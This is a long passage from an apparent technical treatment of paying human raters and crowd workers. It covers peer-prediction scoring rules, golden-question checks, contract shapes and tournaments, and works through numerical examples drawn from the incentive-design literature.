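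The company can separate them if it assumes the worker chooses the effort that is best for him. That effort gives a variance of √(k/d) at a penalty rate of d, so if his variance is 1 at a penalty rate of 4, k is 4. The company can test this by raising the rate to 16, which should halve his variance. If his variance doesn't change, he either cannot do better or is not responding to pay as the model assumes.

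The same test works for raters. Suppose two raters are each right half the time under the $0.70 bonus from the opening example. One would be right 70% of the time if she read the answers, but the bonus is too small to make reading worthwhile. The other cannot tell the answers apart however long she reads. If the company raises the bonus to $1.10, the first rater starts reading and her accuracy rises to 70%, while the other stays at 50%. An improvement shows that a rater was holding back, but a lack of improvement may only mean that the bonus is still too small. A rater also has a reason to hide her ability if she expects the company to use the test to reduce her pay later.

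### Workers who monitor each other

This ambiguity does not arise in Bohren and Kravitz's image-checking model, which assumes that all workers have the same cost and that looking always reveals the answer. When two workers disagree, at least one of them did not look. The firm never needs a third person or a separate group of supervisors.

Bohren and Kravitz (2016), in *Optimal Contracting with Costly State Verification, with an Application to Crowdsourcing*, find that the best contract pays nothing after a mismatch and pays more for matching on the rarer answer. Suppose a firm sends every image to two workers, and 5% of images are obscene. The firm can pay each worker $0.40 when they agree that an image is obscene and about $0.021 when they agree that it is acceptable. A worker who guesses without looking expects $0.02 whichever answer he gives. A worker who looks expects $0.04 but spends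 $0.02 worth of effort, so he does as well as he would by guessing. The firm pays each worker an average of $0.04 per image, a tenth of the $0.40 it would need to pay if the wage were the same for both answers.

Paying by the batch reduces the cost further. If the firm can commit to revealing every check honestly, it can check very rarely and pay a very large wage when it checks a worker's whole batch and every answer matches. With ten images per batch, expected pay is 0.1% above the cost of looking. A worker who guessed on one image would save $0.02 and lose half his expected pay for the batch.

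Few workers would accept those terms. Under Bohren and Kravitz's formula, about 62% of a worker's expected pay comes from the roughly one batch in 16,000 that has at least five obscene images. The model also assumes that workers decide which images to look at before they see any. A worker who had found the first nine acceptable would gain about 0.03 cents on average by looking at the tenth, which would cost him two cents of effort.

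The firm also has a reason to cheat, since it could hide a check and keep the wage. Bohren and Kravitz therefore consider a firm that can hide checks but cannot invent a mismatch. To be credible, this firm must pay whenever it has no mismatch to show. Rare checks then become expensive, because most workers who guess would be paid. More frequent checks allow lower wages but add to the cost of duplicate work, so the firm has to balance the two.

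On platforms such as Amazon Mechanical Turk, the firm usually either accepts a whole batch and pays a fixed wage or rejects it and pays nothing. For J images, each with a probability q of a check, the lowest wage that makes looking worthwhile is

J × cost of looking / [1 − (1 − q + πq)^J]

where π is the share of images with the more common answer. With ten images, the cheapest plan sends about four in five to a second worker and pays each worker about $0.54 per batch. This is the arrangement that costs just under $0.10 per image.

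Bohren and Kravitz also show that this contract is cheaper than checking workers against known answers. If two workers each receive ten images, three of them with known answers, the firm learns about 14 new images. If both workers instead label the same three unknown images among their ten, the firm learns about 17 for the same wages. Known answers can still help by ruling out the equilibrium in which no worker looks at the images.

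These contracts depend on careful workers agreeing almost every time. For workers who make occasional mistakes, Bohren and Kravitz suggest allowing some mismatches, using smaller batches or checking less often. Contracts for raters comparing chatbot answers may need to be far more lenient. The two careful raters in the opening example, who agree on 68% of items, would agree on every item in only about 2% of ten-item batches, so a mismatch between them is weak evidence that either was careless.

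## Paying for agreement between raters

A buyer can reward care even when careful raters often disagree, as long as they earn more on average than careless raters. *Peer prediction* aims to do this by scoring each report on its statistical relation to other people's reports. Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2004) named the method in *Eliciting Informative Feedback*, which proposed it for reviews of products, papers and proposals.

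Paying raters simply for agreeing with each other can reward false reports. Suppose a product is equally likely to be good or poor, and that a good product satisfies 85% of its users while a poor one satisfies 45%. Before trying it, a user should expect the next user to be satisfied with 65% probability. A bad experience will make her suspect that the product is poor, but it should lower that probability only to 54%. If her pay depends on matching the next user's report, she will therefore claim to be satisfied.

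Miller and colleagues instead treat her report as a forecast of the next user's report. The buyer works out the probabilities that her report implies and scores them with a *proper scoring rule*, a formula that gives a forecaster her highest expected score when she states her true belief. One such rule takes the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to the next user's actual report.

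| Her report | Implied chance that the next user reports satisfaction | Score if the next user does | Score if the next user does not | Her expected score after a bad experience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfied | 71% | −0.34 | −1.24 | −0.75 |
| Dissatisfied | 54% | −0.62 | −0.77 | −0.69 |

She now does best by reporting honestly, as long as the next user does too. She only has to report her experience, because the buyer does the calculations.

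The buyer can multiply every score by the same positive number, or add the same amount to each, without affecting a rater's reasons to be honest, so it sets the multiplier high enough to cover the cost of effort. In the opening example, $0.20 worth of reading raises a rater's chance of being right from 50% to 80%. Assume again that the two chatbot answers, A and B, are equally likely to be the better one. If the second rater reads, the first expects −0.63 points for reading and −0.76 for guessing. The gap is 0.136 points, so each point must be worth at least $1.47.

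With two equally likely answers, this amounts to a simple payment for agreement. The score has only two possible values, and at $1.47 a point, a match pays $1.11 more than a mismatch. If the buyer adds just enough to keep pay from going negative, a rater receives $1.11 for a match and nothing for a mismatch. She earns $0.76 on average for $0.20 of work.

To use this method, the buyer must know the probability of each type of product and the chance that a careful rater will give each report about each type, and the raters must share these beliefs. To set the multiplier, the buyer must also know what effort costs the raters. Miller and colleagues suggest estimating the probabilities from past ratings, which works only if the past raters were careful. If a rater has relevant beliefs that the buyer lacks, they suggest asking for them before she sees the product, since she might otherwise adjust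 her report to correct the buyer's forecast.

### When everyone gives the same answer

Honest work is an equilibrium under this rule, but so is everyone choosing A every time, as with the $1.20 matching payment in the opening example. Each rater then earns $1.11 per item without reading anything, compared with an average of $0.76 for honest work. This is an *uninformative equilibrium*, one in which reports don't depend on what the raters have seen.

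Changing the payment formula cannot fix this if the buyer looks at only one item. *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues, 2016) cites a 2005 proof by Jurca and Faltings for two raters and one yes-or-no question. They proved that any payment rule that uses only the raters' answers and makes honesty an equilibrium also has an uninformative equilibrium that pays more than honesty.

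Miller and colleagues show that with three or more raters, the buyer can fund each rater's payment out of another's. The total is then fixed, so the raters cannot increase it by colluding, though each would still save $0.20 by not reading.

### Subtracting the agreement that takes no work

Dasgupta and Ghosh use several items to distinguish careful agreement from empty agreement. Raters who both read will agree more often about the same item than about two different items. Raters who always say A will agree equally often in both cases. The rule works as follows:

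1. Each rater labels several items. For each item, the buyer pairs her with another rater who labelled it.
2. She gets one point if their labels match and none if they don't.
3. The buyer takes some of her other labels, and the same number of labels that the second rater gave to different items. If a share a of her labels and a share b of the second rater's are A, two people labelling at random at those rates would agree with probability ab + (1 − a)(1 − b).
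4. The buyer subtracts this probability from her point or zero, then multiplies the result by a fixed number of dollars.

In the simplest version, step 3 uses one label from each rater, so the buyer subtracts a full point if those two labels match. The table shows expected scores for the raters in the example.

| What the two raters do | Agreement on the same item | Agreement across different items | Score |
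|---|---|---|---|
| Both read and report honestly | 0.68 | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| One reads, the other guesses | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Both guess | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Both always say A | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Both read, one reports the opposite | 0.32 | 0.50 | −0.18 |
| Both read and report the opposite | 0.68 | 0.50 | 0.18 |

Reading earns 0.18 points more than guessing, so a point must be worth at least $0.20 / 0.18, or about $1.11. This is the same as the payment for a match under the earlier rule, but raters who always say A now earn nothing.

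In general, if the two raters are right with probabilities p and q, the expected score for honest work is

2(2p − 1)(2q − 1) × P(A) × P(B)

where P(A) and P(B) are the chances that each answer is correct. (In the case p = q, Dasgupta and Ghosh print this without the 2, but an earlier line of their proof gives the correct 0.18.) The score shrinks when one answer is much more common. If A is correct 95% of the time, careful raters expect only 0.034 points, and each point must be worth $5.85.

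A rater's score can be as low as −1, so Dasgupta and Ghosh suggest adding one point to every score to keep pay from going negative. At $1.11 a point, a careful rater would then earn $1.31 per item and a guesser $1.11. The next section covers how to turn such scores into wages.

### What Dasgupta and Ghosh prove

Dasgupta and Ghosh's theorems assume that effort on each item is all or nothing, and that every rater who makes full effort is right more than half the time. The results also hold if cost and accuracy both rise linearly with effort. They leave open what happens when each further gain in accuracy costs more than the last.

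Full effort and honest reporting on every item is an equilibrium if points are worth enough to cover the effort and two other conditions hold. First, each of a rater's labels must count equally often in the subtractions. Second, she must expect the raters she is compared with to be equally accurate, on average, on all her items. Otherwise, she could skip the items where she expects them to be least accurate. Assigning raters to items at random satisfies the second condition.

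Under another theorem, no equilibrium gives any rater a higher expected score than honest work, as long as the items look alike before anyone works on them. These scores don't include the cost of effort, but in the example honest work is also the best equilibrium after costs once a point is worth more than $1.11. Guessing is an equilibrium too, because a rater gains nothing by reading when everyone else guesses. Raters who all read and report the opposite of what they find do as well as honest ones, though Dasgupta and Ghosh consider this unnatural and risky.

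The buyer can calculate the scores without knowing anyone's ability, but choosing how much to pay per point is harder. A rater who is right only 70% of the time when she reads can expect 0.12 points when scored against a colleague who is right 80% of the time. She will guess unless each point is worth at least $1.67.

### More than two answers

Shnayder and colleagues studied questions with more than two possible answers. Subtracting agreement across items still works for these questions if the answers are *categorical*, meaning that when a rater sees one answer, she thinks her colleague is less likely than before to see each of the other answers. This may hold for labels such as "dog", "cat" and "beaver", but it did not hold for the grades that students gave one another on a large online-course platform.

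Suppose two careful raters grade the same essay and give each pair of grades with these probabilities:

| | Second rater: excellent | Second rater: good | Second rater: poor |
|---|---|---|---|
| First rater: excellent | 12% | 14% | 4% |
| First rater: good | 14% | 10% | 6% |
| First rater: poor | 4% | 6% | 30% |

Honest raters match on 52% of essays, and their ratings of different essays would match 34% of the time, so they score the difference, 0.18. If they both write "good" whenever they think an essay is good or excellent, those figures become 80% and 52%, and they score 0.28. Under the simple rule, they therefore earn more by not distinguishing good essays from excellent ones.

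The *correlated agreement* rule of Shnayder and colleagues corrects this by giving credit for more than exact matches. For each pair of answers i and j, the buyer considers

Δ(i, j) = P(i, j) − P(i)P(j)

which is how much more often the pair occurs on the same item than it would by chance. A pair counts as agreement if Δ is positive. Here "excellent" and "good" occur together 14% of the time, against 9% by chance, so they count as agreeing. The buyer again subtracts the agreement between reports on different items. Honest raters now score 0.28, and so do raters who merge the two grades.

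The rule therefore guarantees *informed truthfulness*, meaning that no combination of strategies pays more than honest work, and any strategy that ignores the items pays strictly less. Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule for two answers meets a higher standard, *strong truthfulness*, under which only relabelling can pay as much as honesty. Informed truthfulness is enough to stop raters from guessing, but it may not get the buyer all the detail they want. In the example, a rater who can quickly tell that an essay isn't poor gains nothing by working out whether it is excellent.

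The buyer must know which pairs of answers are positively correlated, but not how strongly. It can learn this from reports on many items, and the guarantee then holds approximately. Raters gain nothing by distorting what the buyer learns, because no other scoring table would pay them more than the correct one.

### Questions that differ

Those guarantees assume that every item comes from the same pool. *Peer Prediction with Heterogeneous Tasks* (Mandal, Leifer and colleagues, 2016) considers a maps service that asks users whether a restaurant is noisy, serves wine or has wheelchair access. In its three-question example, two honest users average about −0.08 points under correlated agreement, while a user who always says no averages about 0.15.

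Their version calculates a separate scoring table for each question. A pair of answers counts as agreement if it occurs more often on that question than it would by chance on the other questions used for the subtraction. They prove that this restores informed truthfulness under mild conditions, but only for users who follow the same strategy on every question.

A user can still score higher without checking if she answers different kinds of question differently. Suppose the correct answer is yes for 90% of places on half of the questions and for 10% of places on the other half, and users who check are right 80% of the time. One user answers yes to every question in the first half and no to every question in the second. If the other user checks, she scores 0.24 under Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule, compared with 0.18 for honest work. Under the rule of Mandal and colleagues, she scores 0.49, compared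 with 0.33 for honest work.

The buyer can prevent this by using only questions of the same kind for the subtraction. A rater then scores zero for answering by type and 0.065 for honest work. If checking costs the rater $0.20, a point must be worth $3.09 to cover that cost.

Sorting is harder when the items differ in difficulty. Dasgupta and Ghosh warn that raters who can see which items are hard have a reason to skip them. Suppose careful raters are right 90% of the time on easy comparisons and 60% on hard ones, and a point is worth $1.50. Reading an easy comparison earns 0.32 points, or $0.48, and reading a hard one earns 0.02 points, or $0.03. A rater who spends $0.20 on each reading should read the easy comparisons and guess on the rest. The buyer then gets only guesses on the hard items, where it may need help most, and would have to pay at least $10 a point to have them read carefully.

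### Raters who differ, and paying for information

Raters may also differ in taste or in how they use the answers. Mandal and colleagues cite Agarwal and co-authors (2017), who extend correlated agreement to such raters and calculate how much data the buyer needs to learn the scoring tables.

Kong and Schoenebeck proposed another approach, which doesn't require learning the tables. It pays each rater for the *mutual information* between her reports and a colleague's, which measures how much one set of reports reveals about the other. A suitable measure cannot increase when a rater adds noise to her answers or merges them, so a rater earns the most by reporting honestly. However, the measure is hard to estimate, and the earlier versions needed an unlimited number of items for an exact guarantee.

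Kong (2019), in *Dominantly Truthful Multi-task Peer Prediction with a Constant Number of Tasks*, found a measure that needs only twice as many items as there are possible answers. With two answers, the buyer splits the items that both raters labelled into two groups of at least two. In each group, it counts how often each pair of labels occurs and calculates

(number of AA) × (number of BB) − (number of AB) × (number of BA).

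It then multiplies the results for the two groups and pays in proportion to the product.

A rater who always says A gets zero in both groups. If the two raters have opposite tastes, both results tend to be negative, but their product is positive. The buyer therefore doesn't need to know whether careful raters agree or disagree. Honesty is a dominant strategy for each rater. If at least one colleague with related answers is honest, it pays strictly more than any other strategy except relabelling.

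The payments are very noisy with so few items. With four comparisons and two raters who are each right 80% of the time, the product is 1 in about 5.6% of cases, −1 in about 2.4%, and zero otherwise, for an average of 0.032. Reading all four comparisons costs a rater $0.80, so a point would have to be worth almost $25 to cover that cost on average. A careful rater would usually earn nothing and would occasionally owe almost $25. Longer batches make the payments more reliable.

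Kong also shows that the buyer can use these scores to rank raters without ever learning the right answers. If at least three raters give informative reports and their mistakes are independent, the differences in their expected scores are proportional to the differences in their true quality. But Kong's analysis of incentives covers people who already have their answers, such as diners reviewing a restaurant. When answers take effort, honest work can't be a dominant strategy, because no rule of this kind can motivate a rater to work if nobody else does.

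### What several items cannot reveal

Under Kong's rule, a rater who swaps A and B in every answer earns as much as an honest one, even when everyone else is honest. Zheng, Yu and Chen (2021) ask in *The Limits of Multi-task Peer Prediction* when a buyer can make honesty strictly better than any other strategy. The buyer can do so only if it could still tell one rater's answers apart with the labels A and B removed, using only how those answers occur with other people's. This is impossible if A and B are equally common and the buyer doesn't know whether raters tend to agree.

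Dasgupta and Ghosh avoid the problem by assuming that careful raters are right more often than not, and so tend to agree. A rater who swaps her labels while others are honest then loses points, as the table above shows. Correlated agreement also relies on knowing which answers are positively correlated. According to Zheng and colleagues, it makes honesty strictly best if no two answers have the same pattern of positive and negative correlations. "Excellent" and "good" have the same pattern in the essay example, so the rule cannot stop raters from confusing them.

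Using several items reduces what the buyer must know. With categorical answers, the buyer can reward honesty without knowing how common each answer is, whereas Miller and colleagues' rule requires that knowledge. But the buyer still needs to know something about how the answers of careful people relate to one another, and cannot safely learn this from the reports of people who may not be careful.

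### Shared mistakes, collusion and doubt

Dasgupta and Ghosh assume that raters' mistakes are independent given the right answer. Suppose that 10% of comparisons contain an error that all careful raters miss, which leads them to choose the worse answer. Their accuracy falls from 80% to 72%, but their agreement rises to 71% and their score to 0.21. A rater who spots these errors but is otherwise like the others scores only 0.11. At $1.11 a point, she earns about $0.12 for reading that costs her $0.20. As with the water company's faulty gauges, the payment rewards careful people for giving the same answer, even when it is wrong.

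A rater may instead report what she expects the others to say, like the rater in the opening section who noticed the dangerous dose. Miller and colleagues discuss a similar case, in which an employee has an opinion about a plan and some idea of what the boss will think of it. They conclude that no score based on the boss's report can get the employee to reveal only her own opinion. Their best remedy is to ask about more aspects of the item, so that nothing a rater leaves out would help predict the next report. For chatbot answers, a buyer might ask separately about accuracy and style.

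Collusion can defeat the subtraction. Two friends could agree to choose A on odd-numbered items and B on even-numbered ones. They would match on every shared item and half the time across different items, so they would score 0.50 without reading anything. Dasgupta and Ghosh rule this out by assuming that raters don't know who the other raters are. Miller and colleagues suggest choosing the comparison rater at random after the reports are in, and looking for suspicious patterns. Neither precaution helps if all the raters follow the same cue without talking to one another, which "When agreement or accuracy can be had without effort" covers.

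Even honest raters who don't know each other need to believe that others are working for their own effort to be worthwhile. Under Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule, the expected score for reading is proportional to the chance that the second rater reads. If that chance is one half, reading earns 0.09 points, and each point must be worth $2.22 to justify the effort. At $1.50 a point, a rater should read only if she expects the second rater to read at least 74% of the items. Making honest work the best-paid equilibrium may help raters settle on it. Shnayder and colleagues cite their own simulations, in which raters adjusted their behavior according to what paid, and honesty was much more stable under rules of this kind.

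A few trusted raters can remove the equilibrium in which everyone guesses. Dasgupta and Ghosh prove that any chance of being compared with a reliable, honest rater is enough, even if the buyer cannot tell which raters are reliable, but only if points are valuable enough. If everyone else guesses and there is a 5% chance of comparison with a trusted rater who is right 80% of the time, reading earns only 0.009 points. Each point must then be worth more than $22 to cover $0.20 of work. If everyone does read, the buyer will pay each of them an average of $4 for that work.

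## Checks against known answers, and how a noisy score becomes pay

Golden questions, whose answers the company already knows, let it reward care without depending on a rater's colleagues. The company mixes them in with the ordinary comparisons and pays each rater according to how many she gets right. The golden questions need clear answers and must look like the rest of the work, since raters could otherwise save their care for them. (The section "Preference labels: measuring care where raters may rightly disagree" covers how to choose them, and "When agreement or accuracy can be had without effort" covers raters who get their answers from an AI.)

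### What a check costs

Suppose reading a comparison costs a rater $0.20, as before. Golden questions are clearer than ordinary ones, so she gets 90% of them right if she reads and 50% if she guesses. The company makes 5% of the comparisons golden and pays a bonus for each one she gets right. Reading then adds 0.05 × 0.4, or two percentage points, to her chance of earning a bonus on each comparison. To cover the cost of reading, the bonus must be at least $0.20 / 0.02 = $10.

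A careful rater expects 0.05 × 0.9 × $10 = $0.45 per comparison, which is $0.25 more than the $0.20 that reading costs her. The company pays this extra because it cannot fine her. With a pay floor of zero, a guesser expects 0.05 × 0.5 × $10 = $0.25 per comparison, and a careful rater has to earn $0.20 more than that to cover the cost of reading. If the company could fine her, it could pay $5 for a right answer and charge $5 for a wrong one. She would then expect $0.20 for reading and nothing for guessing.

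Checking more often does not reduce this surplus. The bonus would have to be $50 if 1% of the comparisons were golden and $1 if half were. Expected pay would be $0.45 in both cases.

Scoring the golden questions together does reduce the company's payment, much as paying by the batch does for Bohren and Kravitz's image checkers. Suppose a batch of 100 comparisons contains five golden questions, and the company pays only if the rater gets all five right. A careful rater succeeds 59% of the time and a guesser 3%, so a bonus of $35.76 is enough to cover $20 of reading. The company pays a careful rater $21.12 per batch on average, down from $45. She gains nothing by doing half the work, because reading 50 of the comparisons would cost her $10 and earn her about $6.

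The surplus can be much larger when workers can reduce their effort slightly. Zhang and Schoenebeck (2023), in *High-Effort Crowds*, give an example in which a worker who makes full effort bears a cost of $10 and scores 10 points on average, while one who makes 90% effort bears a cost of $9 and scores 9.9. The extra tenth of a point must earn the worker $1 to make up for the extra effort, so each point must be worth $10. If the company could subtract nine points from every score before paying, a diligent worker would earn $10 on average. (Zhang and Schoenebeck subtract 9.9, which would leave her with only $1.) But scores can fall to zero, so a company that cannot fine workers has to pay for all ten points, or $100 on average.

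### Raters who dislike risk

The all-or-nothing bonus is cheap, but it pays a careful rater nothing 41% of the time. A risk-neutral rater would accept this because she cares only about her average pay, but a risk-averse rater would prefer a smaller sum for certain.

For example, suppose a rater's satisfaction with her pay is the square root of the amount, and she would read the whole batch for a guaranteed $20. A 59% chance of $35.76 is worth only as much to her as a guaranteed $12.47, so she won't read the batch for it. The company would have to raise the bonus to about $64, which would raise its average cost per batch from $21 to $38.

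The $10 bonus for each right answer fails with this rater too, although it pays more and varies less. She can already expect $25 per batch by guessing, and reading would raise that by $20, which is worth less to her than the effort.

Liu and colleagues show that if raters were risk-neutral and the company could fine them freely, a payment that rises in proportion to the score would achieve the first-best outcome, however few golden questions the company used. The number of golden questions matters when raters dislike risk, pay has a floor, or both.

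### Two-level and linear contracts

Companies usually turn a score into pay in one of two ways. A *two-level contract*, which Liu and colleagues call a binary contract, pays a base amount plus a fixed bonus if the rater passes a test, such as getting 76 of 100 golden questions right. A *linear contract* pays a base amount plus a fixed sum for each percentage point of the score.

To compare them, suppose a rater takes on a project of 10,000 comparisons. Reading a share η of them costs her $2,000 × η². That is an average of $0.20 each if she reads them all, but each comparison costs her more than the last because she gets tired. Her chance of getting a golden question right is 0.5 + 0.4η. The company wants her to read 75% of the comparisons, which would cost her $1,125 and give her an average score of 80%.

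Under a linear contract, each percentage point of the score must be worth $75, because at the target, reading another 1% of the comparisons would cost her $30 and raise her score by 0.4 points. She breaks even if she receives $75 for every point above 65% and owes $75 for every point below it.

Under a two-level contract, a rater who guesses has almost no chance of passing, so the expected bonus has to cover the whole cost of reading. With 100 golden questions and a pass mark of 77, a bonus of about $1,080 would make the last bit of reading worth exactly what it costs. But the rater has an 81% chance of earning that bonus, so its expected value is only about $880. That is less than the total cost of reading, and she would do better to read nothing. The company needs a larger bonus, and must lower the pass mark so that the larger bonus does not make her read too much.

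The table shows the least risky two-level contract, with no base pay, that gets a risk-neutral rater to read 75% of the comparisons. The last two columns give the standard deviation of her pay, a measure of how much it varies by luck.

| Golden questions | Pass mark | Bonus | Chance of passing | Variation in pay, two-level | Variation in pay, linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 76% | $1,370 | 87% | $460 | $300 |
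| 400 | 77% | $1,220 | 94% | $290 | $150 |
| 1,600 | 78% | $1,250 | 97% | $200 | $75 |

A risk-averse rater needs extra pay to accept this variation, and for small risks the extra is roughly proportional to the variance of pay. Using 16 times as many golden questions cuts that variance to a sixteenth under the linear contract, but only to about a fifth under the two-level contract.

Liu and colleagues prove that this pattern holds generally for risk-averse raters who can choose any level of effort. As the number n of golden questions grows, the company's shortfall from the first-best shrinks in proportion to

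- 1/√(I × n × log n) under the best two-level contract
- 1/(I × n) under the best linear contract.

Raising the number of checks from 100 to 10,000 cuts the shortfall about a hundredfold under linear pay and about fourteenfold under two-level pay. The paper also proves that no contract shape can make the shortfall shrink faster than 1/(I × n), although another shape might give a smaller shortfall at every n.

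The quantity I is the *Fisher information* of a single check, which measures how much the check reveals about a small change in effort. If a careful rater passes a check with probability (1 + c)/2 and a guesser with probability 1/2, then

I = c² / (1 − c²η²).

In the example, c is 0.8 and η is 0.75, so I is exactly 1. If the golden questions were so unclear that careful raters got only 70% of them right, c would be 0.4 and I would be about 0.18. The company would then need 5.7 times as many golden questions to get the same result from a linear contract. For a fixed number of questions, its shortfall would be 5.7 times as large under linear pay and 2.4 times as large under two-level pay, so better questions help more under linear pay.

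Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, extend the two-level result from pass-or-fail checks to a broad class of tests based on maximum likelihood, which picks the effort level that best explains the data. The variance of the outcome again shrinks as 1/√(n log n), and they construct a case in which no such test can improve on that rate.

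The advantage of linear pay depends on how low pay can go. Liu and colleagues limit wages, but the range they allow must include wages so low that a rater would quit even if the job took no effort. For raters who could earn nothing elsewhere, those wages are negative. If the company in the example could not charge raters for low scores, a strictly linear contract would have to pay $75 for every point, starting from zero. A rater who scored 80% would receive $6,000 for $1,125 of reading, and adding more golden questions would not reduce that amount. The two-level contracts in the table never pay less than zero and cost the company only about $1,140 to $1,220 on average.

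The company could also pay nothing for scores up to 65% and $75 for each point above that. With 100 golden questions, a rater who reads 75% of the comparisons almost never scores below 65%, and a guesser almost never scores above it. A careful rater therefore earns nearly the same as under the linear contract, and no rater owes the company money. *Broad Validity of the First-Order Approach in Moral Hazard* (2025) derives contracts of this shape for risk-averse workers and describes its result as the first to justify such contracts.

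### Why a better test can reduce effort

If a company improves its test without changing the contract, its raters may do less work. Suppose the company in the example sets a pass mark of 75% and a bonus of $1,800, then adds more golden questions.

| Golden questions | Share of comparisons she reads | Average score | Chance of passing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 75% | 80.0% | 91% |
| 400 | 72% | 78.6% | 96% |
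| 1,600 | 68% | 77.2% | 98% |
| Perfect measurement | 62.5% | 75.0% | 100% |

With 100 golden questions, a rater whose true accuracy is 75% would pass only about half the time, so she aims for 80% to be safe. A longer test measures her accuracy more precisely, and she needs a smaller margin. If the company could measure her accuracy perfectly, she would read just enough to reach the pass mark. (A very short test also reduces effort, because passing is then largely a matter of luck. With 20 golden questions, she reads about 68% of the comparisons.)

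This response also explains why two-level pay approaches the first-best so slowly. If she kept reading 75% of the comparisons, her chance of failing would be about 0.6% with 400 golden questions and less than one in a million with 1,600. Because she cuts back, her chance of failing is about 4% with 400 questions and 1.6% with 1,600. The company can keep her at 75% by raising the pass mark as the test improves, as in the earlier table, but her average score still ends up close to the mark. Liu and colleagues show that the distance between the two shrinks in proportion to √(log n / n).

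Under linear pay, each extra point earns her $75 whatever her score, and there is no pass mark to aim for. A more precise test therefore makes her pay more predictable without changing how much she reads.

### When effort comes in steps

Frick, Iijima and Ishii (2023), in *Monitoring with Rich Data*, reached the opposite conclusion about the two kinds of contract. They found that two-level pay approaches the first-best as fast as any contract can, and they describe the rate under linear contracts in their model as "highly suboptimal". According to Liu and colleagues, the shortfall in that model shrinks exponentially with the number of checks because the worker can choose only among a finite number of effort levels.

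Suppose a rater can only read every comparison or guess on all of them, so her true accuracy on golden questions is either 90% or 50%. If the pass mark is between the two, she cannot save effort by letting her accuracy slip slightly toward it. Each additional golden question then reduces a careful rater's chance of failing by a roughly constant proportion.

The company must set a lenient cutoff to achieve the fastest rate. With 40 golden questions and a pass mark of 32, a careful rater fails about 1.6% of the time. With a mark of 24, she fails about once in ten million times. A guesser passes 13% of the time at that mark, so the bonus has to be about 14% larger to make reading worthwhile, but the careful rater bears almost no risk. If the company can reduce base pay to match, it saves money. If base pay is already at the floor, the larger bonus adds to the rater's surplus.

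Which result applies depends on how raters choose their effort. If a rater decides once whether to do the job properly or run a script that clicks at random, she has two levels of effort, and a lenient pass mark works well. A rater who decides separately for each comparison can read any share of them, and under a lenient pass mark she would read only a small share.

Liu and colleagues consider the second case more natural for labelling work. They also analyse the case where the company can restrict raters to evenly spaced levels of effort. Closer spacing lets the company get nearer to the effort it wants but makes the levels harder to tell apart, and the best spacing leaves a shortfall of order log n / n. This shortfall is smaller than under two-level pay when raters choose their effort freely, but a company has no obvious way to impose this restriction.

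### Ranking raters against one another

A company that scores raters by peer prediction may not know what a good score is. The scores depend on how careful the other raters are and how hard the comparisons are, so any fixed pass mark might be far too high or too low. Zhang and Schoenebeck propose paying by rank instead. In such a *tournament*, the company fixes the prizes in advance, so it knows its total cost and never has to charge a rater.

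For example, suppose 1,000 identical raters each take on the project of 10,000 comparisons. The company ranks them by their scores on 100 golden questions and pays $1,316 to each of the top 855. If the scores are normally distributed, it is an equilibrium for every rater to read 75% of the comparisons. Each rater then expects to earn $1,125, which exactly covers her effort. The ranking works like a two-level contract whose pass mark adjusts to the group's scores.

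A single prize can provide strong incentives for less money, but it may not pay enough for raters to take part. If two raters competed for one prize, $1,063 would make the last bit of reading worthwhile, but each would expect only half of it, or about $532, for $1,125 of work. Earlier research on tournaments often recommended a single prize for risk-neutral workers. Zhang and Schoenebeck find that the best scheme rewards more people when the design is affected by the requirement that expected pay cover the cost of effort. They also cite Kalra and Shi's finding that the number of prizes should rise as workers become more risk-averse.

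Zhang and Schoenebeck judge a scoring rule by its *sensitivity*, the rate at which the expected score rises with effort, divided by the score's standard deviation. In the example, reading another 10% of the comparisons raises a rater's expected score by four points, which is one standard deviation. If scores are normally distributed and effort only shifts them up or down, a more sensitive rule lets the company get the same effort for less money. With a less sensitive rule, the company would have to give the same total pay to fewer raters to keep the incentive the same.

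Ranking is most useful when something affects every score at once. If a set of golden questions is unusually hard, a fixed pass mark penalizes careful raters, but the order of their scores may not change. Zhang and Schoenebeck cite Green and Stokey, who found that separate contracts are better when there is no common shock and tournaments are better when the shock is uncertain enough.

One drawback of a tournament is that somebody wins even if every rater guesses. *Tournaments with a Standard* (Drugov, Ryvkin and Zhang, 2024) studies contests in which the winners must also reach a minimum level of performance. A company with a few golden questions could require a minimum score on them and rank raters by their peer scores.

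Tournaments can also reward dishonest reports. In a contest with a single prize, a rater may gain from misreporting that makes her score more variable, even if it lowers her average. Suppose ten raters' scores follow the same distribution, so each rater has a 10% chance of winning. If one of them misreports in a way that doubles the standard deviation of her score but lowers its average by half the original standard deviation, her chance rises to 17%.

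Zhang and Schoenebeck propose fixing this by adding random noise to every score before ranking. In this example, noise with four times the original standard deviation makes the trick slightly worse than honesty. It also makes the ranking much less sensitive to effort, so the company would need larger prizes. Zhang and Schoenebeck prove that noise can restore honesty in a single-prize contest with normally distributed scores.

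They also simulated raters using a model fitted to real crowdsourcing data. Most common scoring rules gave raters few opportunities to make their scores more variable, so the rules needed little added noise. Even with that noise, tournaments elicited effort at a much lower cost than linear payments. The evidence that raters would be honest in these tournaments is weaker than the proofs for peer prediction with linear pay, because the simulations tested only a list of dishonest strategies and raters might find others.

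### Keeping honesty worthwhile under any pay scale

Under the peer-prediction rules in the previous section, raters earn the highest *average* score by reporting honestly. That is enough to encourage honesty when raters are risk-neutral and pay is linear in the score, but it may not be when pay depends on a pass mark.

*Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (Zhang, Pennock and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with the correlated agreement rule and two comparisons. Suppose both raters are right 80% of the time and the two answers are equally common. An honest rater scores 1 about 23% of the time, −1 about 5% of the time, and 0 otherwise, for an average of 0.18. A rater who always says A scores exactly 0. If the company pays a bonus for any score of at least 0, the rater who always says A gets it every time without reading the items, while the honest rater misses it about 5% of the time.

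Zhang and colleagues therefore ask for a stronger property, *stochastic dominance*. When the other rater is honest, an honest rater must be at least as likely as a dishonest one to score at or above any given threshold. Honesty is then a best choice under every pay scale that never falls as the score rises, including one with a pass mark, and for every rater who prefers more money to less, however much she dislikes risk.

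A simple way to do this is to turn the score into a lottery. If scores run from −1 to 1, the company can convert an average score of 0.18 into a 59% chance of winning a fixed prize, and a score of 0 into a 50% chance. Because there are only two outcomes, a rater does best by maximizing her chance of winning, which depends only on her average score. Miller and colleagues had already suggested such lotteries for risk-averse raters.

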